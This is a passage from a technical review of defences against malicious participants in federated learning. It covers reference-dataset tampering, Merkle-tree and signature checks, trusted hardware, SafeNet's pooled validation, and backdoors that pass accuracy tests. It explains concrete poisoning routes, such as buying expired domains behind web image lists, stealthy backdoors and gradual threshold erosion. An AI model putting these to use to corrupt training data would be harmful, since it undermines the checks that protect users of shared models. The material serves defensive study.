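These figures are only a rough guide, because the same results are inconsistent. SafeFL-ML, one of the paper's own methods, excludes every participant whose loss is above the median, so it should flag about half of them even when nobody is malicious. Yet the paper reports that it classifies 92 to 99 percent of participants correctly in that case.

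Even a moderate false positive rate can mean that most flagged participants are honest. If 5 of 100 participants are malicious, and a test catches all 5 but also flags 18 percent of the honest ones, then 17 of the 22 flagged participants are honest.

Other papers from 2025 disagree about how hard the problem is. *FedGuard* (2025) reports that defences based on trusted data get much worse when participants' data differ greatly, and *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) finds that defences that judge updates by their content misclassify legitimate ones. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), however, reports almost no false positives for its own defence in a non-IID setting. All three papers propose a new defence, and stressing the failures of older ones helps justify it.

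*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) says that a wrongly flagged participant can lose its reputation, payments and the chance to join future projects. The paper asks developers to consider whether excluding a legitimate participant does more harm than missing an attacker. Excluding the specialist hospital might, since nobody else can supply the same data.

### Remedies and what they cost

Stratified sampling draws a set number of examples from each class, so no known class is missing. It works only for categories someone has labeled, and it can give rare classes too much influence. If half the reference scans showed the rare disease, an attacker could raise accuracy on rare cases by 20 points and lower it on common ones by 15. Measured accuracy would rise by 2.5 points, while accuracy across all patients would fall by 14.3. The validator can prevent this by weighting each group's results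 by its real share of patients. But if only 50 of the scans are common cases, one changed answer among them moves the weighted score by almost 2 points, far more than the specialist hospital's real improvement of 0.2.

A validator can instead score each class separately and accept an update that helps at least one class without harming any other by more than a set tolerance. The specialist hospital would pass if the tolerance were above one point, but measuring such small changes takes many examples. At 90 percent accuracy, ten examples per class give a standard error of 9.5 points. Reducing this to 3 points takes 100 examples per class, which means 1,000 for ten classes and 10,000 for a task with 100 classes, like Purchase. Testing more classes also makes it more likely that an honest update will be rejected. If an honest update has a 5 percent chance of failing on each of ten classes, and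 the chances are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of failing on at least one. A wider tolerance reduces these failures, but it also lets an attacker whose update helps one class do more damage to all the others, up to the tolerance in every round.

Soft weights reduce the influence of unusual participants and attackers alike without removing it. BANT also carries over part of each participant's weight from one round to the next, which was half in the experiments. At that setting, an honest participant with a weight of 0.10 whose update fails once drops to 0.05, then recovers to 0.075 after a normal round. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers also keep weight this way. BANT therefore ignores any update that fails to lower the reference loss, whatever its sender's weight. This limits the damage, but the specialist hospital then contributes nothing in rounds when its update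 fails.

Suspensions can also be short. The methods in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* ignore a flagged update for one round and let the participant try again in the next, partly to avoid permanently losing honest participants. If one failure meant permanent exclusion, an honest participant with an independent 18 percent chance of wrongly failing each round would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting ten rounds. But short suspensions let an attacker keep trying until an update passes. They also help only participants that fail by chance, whereas the specialist hospital would fail repeatedly.

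That hospital needs a way to appeal. It could ask another hospital with similar patients to test the update, or offer labelled scans for the reference dataset. But an attacker who controls two participants could have one vouch for the other, and an attacker who can add scans to the dataset could choose some of the examples used to test updates. Independent reviewers would make both attacks harder, although fake participants could overwhelm them with appeals. Training may also continue for many rounds before a review ends, so a successful appeal would mostly help the hospital's future updates.

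## Protecting the reference dataset from tampering

An attacker who can change the reference dataset no longer needs to disguise a poisoned update, because the update may then score better than honest ones. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned reference dataset, and they tested it only with clean datasets.

### From collection to renewal

Many people handle a reference dataset besides the participants, and some of them could corrupt it.

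| Stage | Who could corrupt the dataset | How |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A contributor, or the owner of a website that supplies examples | Supplying false examples |
| Labelling | An annotator, or whoever merges the annotators' work | Mislabelling chosen examples |
| Distribution | Whoever sends out the copies, or someone who intercepts them | Sending different versions to different participants |
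| Storage | An insider, an intruder, or a participant with its own copy | Replacing examples or labels |
| Use | The validator, or whoever runs its computer | Testing on other data, picking favourable examples or reporting a false score |
| Renewal | Anyone who can propose or approve changes | Adding bad examples or removing good ones |

Examples from the web are cheap to corrupt. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who downloads the images gets whatever those addresses hold that day. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and other agencies, including the US National Security Agency and the FBI, describe how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the images. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M collection. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly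 before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the snapshot captures the edit before anyone reverts it.

A reference dataset is small enough to make without collecting data from the web. Cao and colleagues propose that the service provider have its own employees create and label the data. They cite Google, which had staff type on its phone keyboard to produce a reference dataset for next-word prediction. This keeps outsiders away from the data, but an insider could still tamper with it, a risk Cao and colleagues also mention. If two employees label every example independently and a third settles disagreements, one dishonest annotator can't easily change a label. Employees may also be unrepresentative, since Google's staff probably don't type like the average phone user.

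A provider can also reuse data it already trusts. In *Federated Art Chase*, the reference images come from the first-stage training data, and the provider keeps a separate set to evaluate the model. If someone corrupted only the reference images, updates could score well while accuracy on the evaluation set fell, which would alert the provider.

### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

SHA-256, a common function for computing the hashes that participants compare, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single label completely changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the publisher to one exact version of the file.

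A single hash for the whole dataset shows that something has changed but not where. A Merkle tree can also locate the change. It is built by hashing each example together with its label, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one value, the root, is left. Suppose a participant wants to check its copy of four road-sign photographs. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

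| What is hashed | Published hash | Participant's hash |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 and its label | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| Photograph 2 and its label | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Photograph 3 and its label | b852 | 41de |
| Photograph 4 and its label | 07e9 | 07e9 |
| Hashes of 1 and 2 | d46b | d46b |
| Hashes of 3 and 4 | 5a90 | e2c3 |
| The two hashes above (root) | 81fc | 1b77 |

The participant first compares the roots, which differ. It then compares the two hashes below the root and finds that photographs 1 and 2 are unchanged. The next comparison leads to photograph 3, whose label someone has changed from "speed limit" to "stop". The participant downloads that example again and recomputes the root, which now matches.

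With 1,024 examples, the participant could find a single changed example in ten such steps. A validator can also use the tree to prove that an example it tested belongs to the agreed dataset, by supplying the ten neighbouring hashes needed to compute the root from that example. The participants should commit to the scoring code as well, since an attacker could change that code instead of the photographs.

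These checks assume that the published root is genuine. If an attacker can change both the dataset and the web page that lists its root, the altered dataset will still match the listed root. To prevent this, the publisher digitally signs the root with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends signing the original dataset and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

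A dishonest publisher could still sign two datasets and send one to each half of the participants. If everyone has to read the root from the same append-only ledger, such as a blockchain, which people can add to but not rewrite, they will all see the same value. The agencies advise checking the database's certificate before every training run, and aborting the run and auditing the data if the check fails.

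A server that keeps its reference dataset private can publish a root too. It should add a random number to each example before hashing, because outsiders could otherwise guess short records and test their guesses against the hashes. Participants can't judge the quality of the hidden data from the root, but an auditor who later inspects the dataset can use the root to tell whether the server switched the data.

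A hash can prove that the dataset's bytes are unchanged, but not that its labels are correct. In the earlier case where every node's copy had ten sevens labelled "one", all the roots would match and all the signatures would be valid. A hash of the dataset also can't prove that a validator used that dataset to compute a score. Other participants can repeat the test if they have the update and the examples, but if either is secret, they need other evidence.

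### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains remote attestation, which lets someone elsewhere check what the environment is running. The checker sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing that number and a hash of the environment's initial code and settings. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

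Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, use this hardware in Citadel++, a system for training a company's model on data from several owners, such as hospitals. Each party encrypts its files and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage. It then sends the keys and a description of the training session, which all parties have agreed on, to a key service that also runs in a trusted environment. The session can include a confidential test dataset. The key service releases the keys only to environments that attestation shows are running the right code with the agreed description. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody can alter a dataset after its owner has uploaded it.

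A virtual machine's attestation report usually covers little more than the firmware that starts it, so an operator could pass attestation and then load altered software. To prevent this, Citadel++ puts hashes of the operating system's core files into the firmware. The report also covers a policy that blocks remote logins and contains the root of a hash tree for the application software. Linux checks each block of that software against the tree when reading it. The same kind of tree could protect a reference dataset on disk.

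However, Citadel++ doesn't score individual updates. It adds a random mask to each one, and the masks cancel only when the updates are added together, leaving some privacy noise in the sum. The code that combines the updates can therefore test the new model but not a single participant's contribution. To score updates, the system would have to test each one before masking it.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test itself on trusted hardware, which then publishes a signed statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test dataset. A validator could produce such a statement for every update, and participants could check it without seeing the update.

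Testing a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters on Schnabl and colleagues' prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Most of the gap comes from not using a graphics processor, and they expect that graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Citadel++ can use such processors, and the training time it added varied with the size of the model. Isolating the model owner's training code added 3.6 percent to the time per training step for a 12-layer language model and 44.3 percent for a small digit classifier.

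All these guarantees depend on the hardware, and Chen and colleagues do not analyse attacks on it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a computer's memory and its socket to extract secrets. Such attacks require physical access, so they are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. A bank that runs a validator in its own server room has that access, so its rivals have reason to doubt its attestation reports.

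*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker without physical access can use software to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their attestation keys. With those keys, the attacker could sign a report for a test that never took place.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several vendors, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the data. This matters less for a shared reference dataset, because every participant already has it, although the model updates could still leak.

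### Pooling the dataset

If the participants don't trust any one party to supply the reference dataset, each can supply part of it. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) describes such a system for data owners who want to keep their examples secret. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which each owner splits its data into random-looking pieces and sends them to different servers. No single server can read anything from its pieces, but the servers can compute an agreed result together.

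In SafeNet, each data owner sets aside some examples for validation, trains a model on the rest, and sends both to the servers as secret shares. The servers combine the validation examples into one dataset, measure every model's accuracy on it, and exclude any model whose accuracy doesn't exceed a threshold, φ. The remaining models vote on each prediction instead of being averaged. All owners contribute the same number of validation examples, so an attacker can't dominate the test by sending more.

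Corrupt owners can still fill their own shares of the dataset with false examples. Suppose a clean model matches the labels on 90 percent of the honest examples and none of the corrupted ones, while a poisoned model matches the labels on 10 percent of the honest examples and all of the corrupted ones. If a fraction *c* of the dataset is corrupted, the clean model scores 0.9(1 − *c*) and the poisoned model scores 0.1(1 − *c*) + *c*.

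| Share corrupted | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 44.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The poisoned model overtakes the clean model when about 44 percent of the dataset is corrupted. The threshold is this high because the poisoned model here is very bad at the real task. If the clean model's accuracy on honest examples is higher by *d*, the poisoned model overtakes it when the corrupted fraction of the dataset reaches *d*/(1 + *d*). For a poisoned model with 85 percent accuracy on honest examples, *d* is 0.05 and the threshold is 4.8 percent. One corrupt owner among 20 could exceed that threshold by corrupting the 5 percent of the dataset they control.

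SafeNet checks each model against a threshold instead of ranking the models, so a change in their order doesn't by itself exclude the clean one. With a threshold of 0.3, the clean model in the table passes until two thirds of the dataset is corrupted, and the poisoned model passes once the corrupted share exceeds 22 percent.

### How many pooled examples SafeNet needs

Chaudhari and colleagues calculate how large the pooled dataset must be for every clean model to pass. There are *m* owners, of whom *t* are corrupt, and a clean model is wrong on an honest example with probability at most *p*. In the worst case, it is also wrong on every example from the corrupt owners. All clean models then pass with probability at least 1 − ε if the dataset has at least

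(2 + δ)·*m*·ln(1/ε) / (δ²·(*m* − *t*)·*p*)

examples, where

δ = ((1 − φ)*m* − *t*)/((*m* − *t*)*p*) − 1

The quantity δ, which must be positive, measures how far a clean model's expected errors are below the number the threshold allows. With 20 owners, 8 of them corrupt, a 20 percent error rate and a threshold of 0.3, δ is 1.5. In this case, 60 examples, or only three per owner, give a 99 percent chance that every clean model passes.

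The required number of examples is small because the threshold is so low. A clean model in this case should score at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on average. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.4 would require about 230 examples, and a threshold of 0.45 about 1,400. A stricter test could exclude more poisoned models, but it needs a much bigger dataset.

The formula does not show whether the test will exclude poisoned models. The proof of SafeNet's accuracy assumes that they all pass and relies on the clean models to outvote them. This works only if the number of corrupt owners is below *m*(1 − 2*p*)/(2(1 − *p*)), which is 7.5 in the example. With 8 corrupt owners, the 12 clean models would cast about 9.6 correct votes out of 20, so the attackers could win even though every clean model had passed the test.

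The proof also assumes that clean models make mistakes independently, but models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult examples.

### SafeNet's results and costs

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SafeNet with a single model trained on all the owners' combined data using secure multi-party computation. The table shows their results for Fashion-MNIST with ten owners, one of them corrupt. The single model's training figures are for ten passes through the data.

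| | Single model | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the backdoor attack | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Backdoor success | 100% | 0% |
| Success on chosen images that are easy to classify | 100% | 0% |
| Success on chosen images that are hard to classify | 100% | 32% |
| Secure computation time for training | 3.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Data exchanged between servers | 2,803 GB | 76 GB |
| Time per prediction | 3.5 ms | 26 ms |

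In the simpler task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, SafeNet stopped the backdoor with up to 9 of 20 owners corrupt. These results are better evidence for the vote than for the pooled test. The corrupt owners drew their validation examples at random from mostly clean data, so they hardly interfered with the test. Also, nine honest models can outvote one poisoned model without any filter.

SafeNet needs little secure computation because each owner trains its own model outside the system and submits it once. In federated learning, the servers would have to test the updates in every round. At 6 minutes and 76 GB per round, 100 rounds would take about ten hours and 7.6 terabytes. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of validation examples, so a smaller dataset would reduce them. Each owner contributed 10 percent of its training data to validation, or about 6,000 examples in all.

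Secrecy also makes corrupted examples harder to find. The servers hold only random-looking pieces, so nobody can look through the pooled dataset and notice a shirt labelled as trousers.

### Auditors who screen contributed data

In BDFL, Zhang and colleagues' blockchain design, a committee of auditors judges model updates and checks contributed examples before using them. The auditors start with a public validation dataset and a global model. Participants send them samples of their own data, with noise added for privacy. The auditors measure the model's accuracy on the public dataset and on each contribution, and reject any contribution on which the model is much less accurate. They add the rest to the validation dataset and repeat the process periodically, as participants join or collect new data.

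Every auditor tests each update and reports its accuracy. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, discards outlying reports and averages the rest. It rejects the update if this average is more than two standard deviations below the mean for the last 20 epochs. For example, if the mean is 80 percent and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, the contract rejects an update whose average accuracy is below 78 percent.

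A failed update halves its sender's reputation, while one that scores two standard deviations above the mean adds 0.02. A participant that drops from 0.5 to 0.25 needs 13 such updates to recover. Auditors also put down a deposit, which they lose if they repeatedly report wrong results.

In a simulation with 100 participants, 30 of them malicious, the attack lowered the average accuracy of updates by 0.73 percent on MNIST and 2.49 percent on CIFAR-10 with the reputation system, and by 10.28 and 19.20 percent without it. The malicious participants sent poisoned updates but didn't try to corrupt the validation dataset, so the simulation didn't test the screening of contributions.

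Patient attackers could also lower the threshold. Suppose they supply 30 percent of the accepted updates and always score at the threshold, while honest updates continue to average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 1. Once these scores fill the 20-epoch history, the mean falls to 79.4 and the standard deviation rises to 1.24, which lowers the threshold from 78 to 76.9. If the attackers then score at the new threshold, it falls to about 75.8. By this calculation, attackers who supply more than a fifth of the accepted updates can keep lowering the threshold indefinitely.

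### When a model checks its own test data

BDFL's screening is circular because it uses the model to help choose the data for testing later versions of that model. If the model is already accurate, the screening can filter out contributions full of obviously wrong labels. It works less well for examples the model still gets wrong, which may be the ones the dataset needs most. In the earlier example, the hospitals' model recognised only 20 percent of rare cases. If the specialist hospital contributed correctly labelled scans of that disease, the auditors would see low accuracy and reject them.

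A poisoned model makes the problem worse. It may already have a backdoor that makes it classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The screening would then accept an attacker's photographs of such signs labelled "speed limit", because the labels match the model's predictions, and reject an honest participant's photographs correctly labelled "stop".

An attacker can get some false labels past a clean model too. Suppose the model is 90 percent accurate on the public dataset. The attacker contributes 90 easy examples that the model gets right and 10 with false labels. The model is also 90 percent accurate on this contribution, so the contribution looks normal.

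People can avoid this circularity by checking a random sample of each contribution by hand, regardless of the model's accuracy on it. If 10 percent of the labels are false, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of containing at least one. Low accuracy could also lead to a closer review instead of a rejection. For example, a doctor could look at the specialist hospital's scans and confirm that the labels were right and the model was wrong.

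### Who approves renewals

A reference dataset goes out of date as the world changes, for instance when hospitals buy new scanners. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance calls this data drift and suggests that gradual changes usually indicate drift, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. That is a poor test for proposed changes to a reference dataset, because an attacker can make them gradually. Replacing 1 percent of the examples with false ones every month would corrupt about 5 percent in five months, enough for the stealthier poisoned model from the pooling example to score higher than a clean one.

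Requiring several signatures for each new version would stop one participant from changing the dataset alone. If four banks share a dataset and at most one is dishonest, three signatures are a sensible requirement. The dishonest bank can't block a change that the other three support or get two conflicting versions approved. Any two groups of three banks have at least two members in common, so at least one honest bank would have to sign both versions.

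Voting on the reference dataset assumes that most participants are honest, which the dataset was supposed to make unnecessary. A malicious majority could choose examples that favour its own updates. FLTrust can sometimes withstand a malicious majority because the attackers have no control over its reference data. SafeNet's filter, like voting, assumes that most owners are honest. An outside body, such as a regulator or a medical association, could approve changes instead, but the participants would then have to trust its judgement and security.

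Each approved version needs its own root and a stated round in which it takes effect, or some nodes will test updates on the old examples while others use the new ones. Any threshold based on past scores also needs recalculating. In BDFL, if a renewal added harder examples and lowered every model's accuracy from 80 to 76 percent, honest updates would fall below the old limit of 78. The contract appears to add only accepted updates to its history, so the limit might never adjust. The auditors could avoid this by testing recent models on the new dataset before it takes effect and recalculating the limit from those scores.

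The participants can also keep part of the original dataset unchanged and report scores on the old and new examples separately. An update that does well only on the new examples may come from a participant with new data, or from the person who added those examples. If the new examples turn out to be false, going back to the old dataset won't undo the harmful updates already passed, so the participants should save a copy of the model each time before they renew the dataset.

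## Harmful updates that pass an intact test

Even if every label in a reference dataset is right and nobody has altered it, a harmful update can still pass the test. The case for the defence rests on four premises:

- A harmful update makes the model worse on the reference data.
- The attacker can't fit its update to the test.
- One round's score is enough to judge an update.
- A model that does well on the reference data is the model the participants want.

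An intact dataset doesn't guarantee any of them.

### A backdoor that leaves the score unchanged

Suppose a model classifies road signs, and the reference dataset has 1,000 photographs, none of which shows a sign with a sticker. The current model classifies all 1,000 correctly. An update makes the model classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign but changes nothing else. The updated model still classifies all 1,000 photographs correctly, with the same probabilities, so neither the error rate nor the loss changes. An attacker's update that also contains some honest training can score as well as an honest update.

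The score is accurate, because the update does no harm on ordinary photographs. But the participants also want a model that reads stop signs with stickers, and they can't use the reference data to check whether they have one. They could add photographs of the trigger if they knew what it was, but the attacker chooses it.

A larger dataset helps only if the harmful inputs occur naturally. If one photograph in 100,000 shows the sticker, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance of including such a photograph. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 300,000 photographs, and a few wrong answers among so many would hardly change the score.

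*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies backdoors that affect real but rare inputs, so they need no artificial trigger. In one test, the attacked model classified Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and in another it mislabelled people in traditional Cretan costume. The standard training and test sets contained none of these pictures. The attacks worked when only 0.5 to 1 percent of participants were malicious. Wang and colleagues warn that such errors can fall mainly on small groups of people, whose results have little effect on average accuracy.

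They also prove that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. This is a worst-case result, so some backdoors may still be easy to find.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model, then checks the model's accuracy on held-out data. The company can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key for slightly changing any application so that the model approves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key who can query both the clean model and the backdoored one can't feasibly find even one input on which they differ, so no reference dataset the bank could realistically collect would reveal the backdoor.

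The company in this example controls the whole training process, while a participant in collaborative training controls only its own updates and may be unable to plant anything so precise. The proof shows a limit to what testing on examples can establish, but it doesn't show that participants can carry out this attack.

### Limits on length and direction

Defenders can reply that a validator doesn't have to detect a backdoor if it can stop any one update from changing the model much. Cao and colleagues kept backdoor success to 3 percent or less using FLTrust's rescaling and direction check.

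*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found that limiting the length of updates can be enough to stop an attack. The experiments used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. One malicious participant took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates had a length below 2. Capping the length at 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A cap of 5 didn't stop it, but adding a little random noise to the model helped.

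Honest participants in this experiment could also hold correctly labelled sevens from the targeted writers, so their updates could undo some of the damage. With rarer inputs, honest participants may have no such examples to correct the model. This may be why the backdoors in Wang and colleagues' experiments survived both Krum and limits on update length. Filtering also removed honest participants whose data were unusually diverse.

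*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger attacker, who knew the defence and every honest update. On CIFAR-10, one malicious participant out of 20 could defeat a limit on update length. The backdoor worked on 90 percent of triggered images, while the model's ordinary accuracy was 88 percent, so a normal test would not have revealed the backdoor.

A direction check has a similar weakness. An update that consists mostly of useful training can pass it and still plant a backdoor, as happened in *Federated Art Chase*. Limits on length and direction work best against backdoors that require a large change to the model or one that conflicts with the reference update. They protect much less against a small change that no honest participant's data would reverse.

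The validator can also use clean data to repair the model. Fenaux and colleagues added fine-tuning to several defences, training the combined model further on 2,000 clean images, fewer than the average participant held. The table shows how many of the 20 participants had to be malicious to break each defence. The last column gives the backdoor's success rate with the number of malicious participants in the previous column, or with eight where the defence held.

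| Defence | Needed without fine-tuning | Needed with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% |
| Limit on length | 1 | 4 | 68% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 85% |

Multi-Metrics compares updates by several measures of distance and keeps the most typical 30 percent. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious participant. Fenaux and colleagues explain that filters catch updates that differ greatly from honest ones, while fine-tuning removes the weaker backdoors that get through.

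The three best combinations are a clear improvement, but "held" means only that the backdoor worked less than half the time. A car that misreads 14 percent of stickered stop signs is still dangerous. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors survive further training, so fine-tuning gives no general guarantee.

### Public and secret test data

When every participant holds the reference dataset, the attacker can score an update privately and send it only if it will pass. The attacker can also train on the reference examples, which may lower the reference loss more than honest training would but leave the model no better on other data. Keeping the dataset secret prevents both, but then the other participants can't check the scores.

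An attacker who knows the test can't always beat it. FLTrust withstood an adaptive attack designed by Cao and colleagues, in which the attacker knew the reference update, although a stronger attack might have done more damage.

The test examples don't have to stay secret forever, only until the attacker can no longer change its update. Zeno's theorem relies on this by assuming that the server draws samples after the updates arrive. Participants who don't trust a server can get a similar effect with a public procedure:

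1. They agree on a large pool of, say, 10,000 examples and publish its hash.
2. Each participant trains and publishes a commitment, which is a hash of its update, before a deadline.
3. After the deadline, a public source produces a random number, and an agreed formula uses it to select 200 examples from the pool.
4. The participants reveal their updates. Anyone can check that an update matches its hash, test it on the 200 examples and compare the result with the official score.

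Suppose an update makes the model wrong on 2 percent of the pool. If the attacker knew the 200 test examples in advance, they could keep the model right on all of them. If the examples are drawn after the deadline, the chance that the draw misses every affected example is about 2 percent. For an update that affects only 0.1 percent of the pool, that chance is 82 percent. The procedure is therefore much better at exposing broad damage than narrow damage. Even when the draw includes affected examples, the validator may mistake a few wrong answers for ordinary noise.

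In *DeRelayL*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a related design in which participants take turns improving a model. Each trainer publishes a hash of its finished model and then a hash of an encrypted copy. Another node publishes the test data only after both hashes are public. The encryption lets anyone confirm that the committed model produced the reported answers, without giving them the model. The test examples can be used as training data in the next round.

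New test data in every round would stop attackers from studying a fixed pool, but whoever supplies the examples will know them in advance. Duan and colleagues recognise that the supplier could collude with a trainer, but they argue that honest participants would abandon a blockchain with dishonest records and that cheaters don't benefit in the long run. That seems too optimistic, since a supplier could leak the examples privately and the published records would look normal. Drawing from an agreed pool removes this risk, provided nobody controls the draw.

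An update can also pass by luck. A trainer in DeRelayL could add a little noise to the model it received and claim to have trained it. This is riskier because the system returns deposits only to the trainers of the best-scoring models, but Duan and colleagues accept that a lucky cheat may still get through.

Drawing from a pool can also give an attacker extra chances to pass. If an attacker can cancel an unfavourable draw and force another, a 10 percent chance of passing becomes 19 percent. An attacker with 20 fake participants could commit to 20 updates and reveal only those that pass. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would pass 88 percent of the time. Treating every unrevealed update as a failure and keeping its sender's deposit would make this expensive.

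The server could also cheat by leaving out an honest participant's update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses this with a cryptographic proof that covers the complete list of submissions, so the proof fails if the server adds or omits one. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing any individual update or learning which ones the server accepted.

The pool is still public, so an attacker can train on all 10,000 examples. This is less of a problem than training on 200, because a model that handles 10,000 varied examples has probably learned much of the real task. But a test drawn from the pool can't expose the backdoor if no example in the pool contains the trigger.

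### Scores kept over time

Attackers have defeated per-round scoring by exerting a small, consistent influence over many rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that FLTrust's error on MNIST rose from 3.4 to 88.7 percent with one fake participant for every five genuine ones. The attacker didn't know the defence or the honest participants' data, so keeping the reference dataset secret wouldn't have prevented the attack.

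Damage on this scale is easy to see in the finished model. A validator could catch it earlier by regularly comparing the current model with a copy saved, say, 50 rounds before, and restoring the copy if the reference loss has risen. This would limit general damage, but it wouldn't identify the attackers or reveal a backdoor.

To identify them, the validator needs a record of each participant's behaviour. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that rules without such a record can fail however long training lasts. Their theorem covers any method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the senders' names in each round. For some problems, the remaining error is at least proportional to

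δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of malicious participants, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the curvature of the loss. Doubling the malicious share therefore doubles this minimum. The theorem concerns rules that use only the participants' gradients, so it doesn't prove that Zeno or FLTrust must fail, since both also use trusted data.

The proposed remedy is momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its gradients. If the average keeps 90 percent of its old value each round and takes 10 percent from the new gradient, independent noise shrinks to about 23 percent of its original size. A constant push in one direction keeps its full size, so it becomes easier to notice.

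Similarly, averaging a participant's scores over 100 rounds reduces the random error to a tenth of its size in one round, provided each round uses new test examples. Gauntlet, for example, combines small random tests with a lasting ranking of participants, according to *Covenant-72B* (2026). But averaging does not help detect a backdoor that has no effect on any single score.

A record is also useful only if participants keep the same identity. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different participants can be malicious in each round, their negative result applies to every method, with or without memory. They suggest registering everyone in advance. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) points to attackers who disconnect and return with a new strategy. If they can return under a new name, they lose their bad scores. Giving newcomers little weight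 makes a new name less useful to attackers, but it also reduces the influence of honest newcomers.

A validator may have almost no history for individual phones. If a server picks 1,000 of ten million phones in each of 1,000 rounds, the average phone takes part 0.1 times. A validator can build a long record for a hospital that takes part in every round, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that a malicious participant of this kind can also attack in every round.

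A good record can protect an attacker. Under Jia and colleagues' reputation rule, a participant that has passed every test for a long time has a reputation close to 1. If it then fails every round, its reputation takes 14 rounds to fall below one half. Discounting old scores faster would shorten this period, but a few unlucky results would then lower an honest participant's reputation more.

Abed and colleagues make the penalty depend on the strength of the evidence. They permanently remove a participant only when the public record proves that it broke the rules, for instance by submitting an exact copy of another participant's update. Unusual statistics lead only to a temporary suspension, because honest participants with unusual data can produce them too.

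## Privacy and data-sharing costs

A validator needs real examples to test on and a separate copy of each participant's update. Participants may have good reasons to keep both private.

### Giving away the reference examples

Hospitals that build a shared reference dataset from their own records have to give some of those records away. A few hundred scans may be a tiny part of what a hospital holds, but the hospital can't take back copies once it has sent them out. If 20 hospitals each hold the same 1,000 scans, a break-in at any one of them exposes all 1,000 patients.

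The most useful examples can also be the most sensitive. The dataset needs rare cases to test a specialist hospital's updates fairly, but a patient with a rare disease is easier to identify than one with a common disease, even without a name on the scan.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent or certain kinds of scientific research. A patient who agreed to one hospital's research hasn't necessarily agreed to sharing the scan with 19 others. Patients can withdraw their consent at any time, and the hospital may then have to delete the scan and tell every recipient about the deletion. The participants would then need a new version of the dataset with a new hash.

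In the United States, HIPAA's privacy rule lets hospitals share patient records without permission once they have removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or an expert has certified that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing the name from a detailed head scan may not be enough to hide the patient's identity, because software can reconstruct the face from the scan.

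Public data avoid these problems if the publisher had permission to release them. The 100 public heart recordings that Molodtsov and colleagues used worked well for a common condition, but a rare disease may have no public collection. A provider that trained its model on public data, as in *Federated Art Chase*, can keep some of those examples for testing. Owners can also use SafeNet's secret sharing to pool examples without showing them to anyone.

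### Adding noise to contributed examples

Contributors can also add noise to their examples before sharing them. Differential privacy measures the protection this gives. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε means more protection and more noise.

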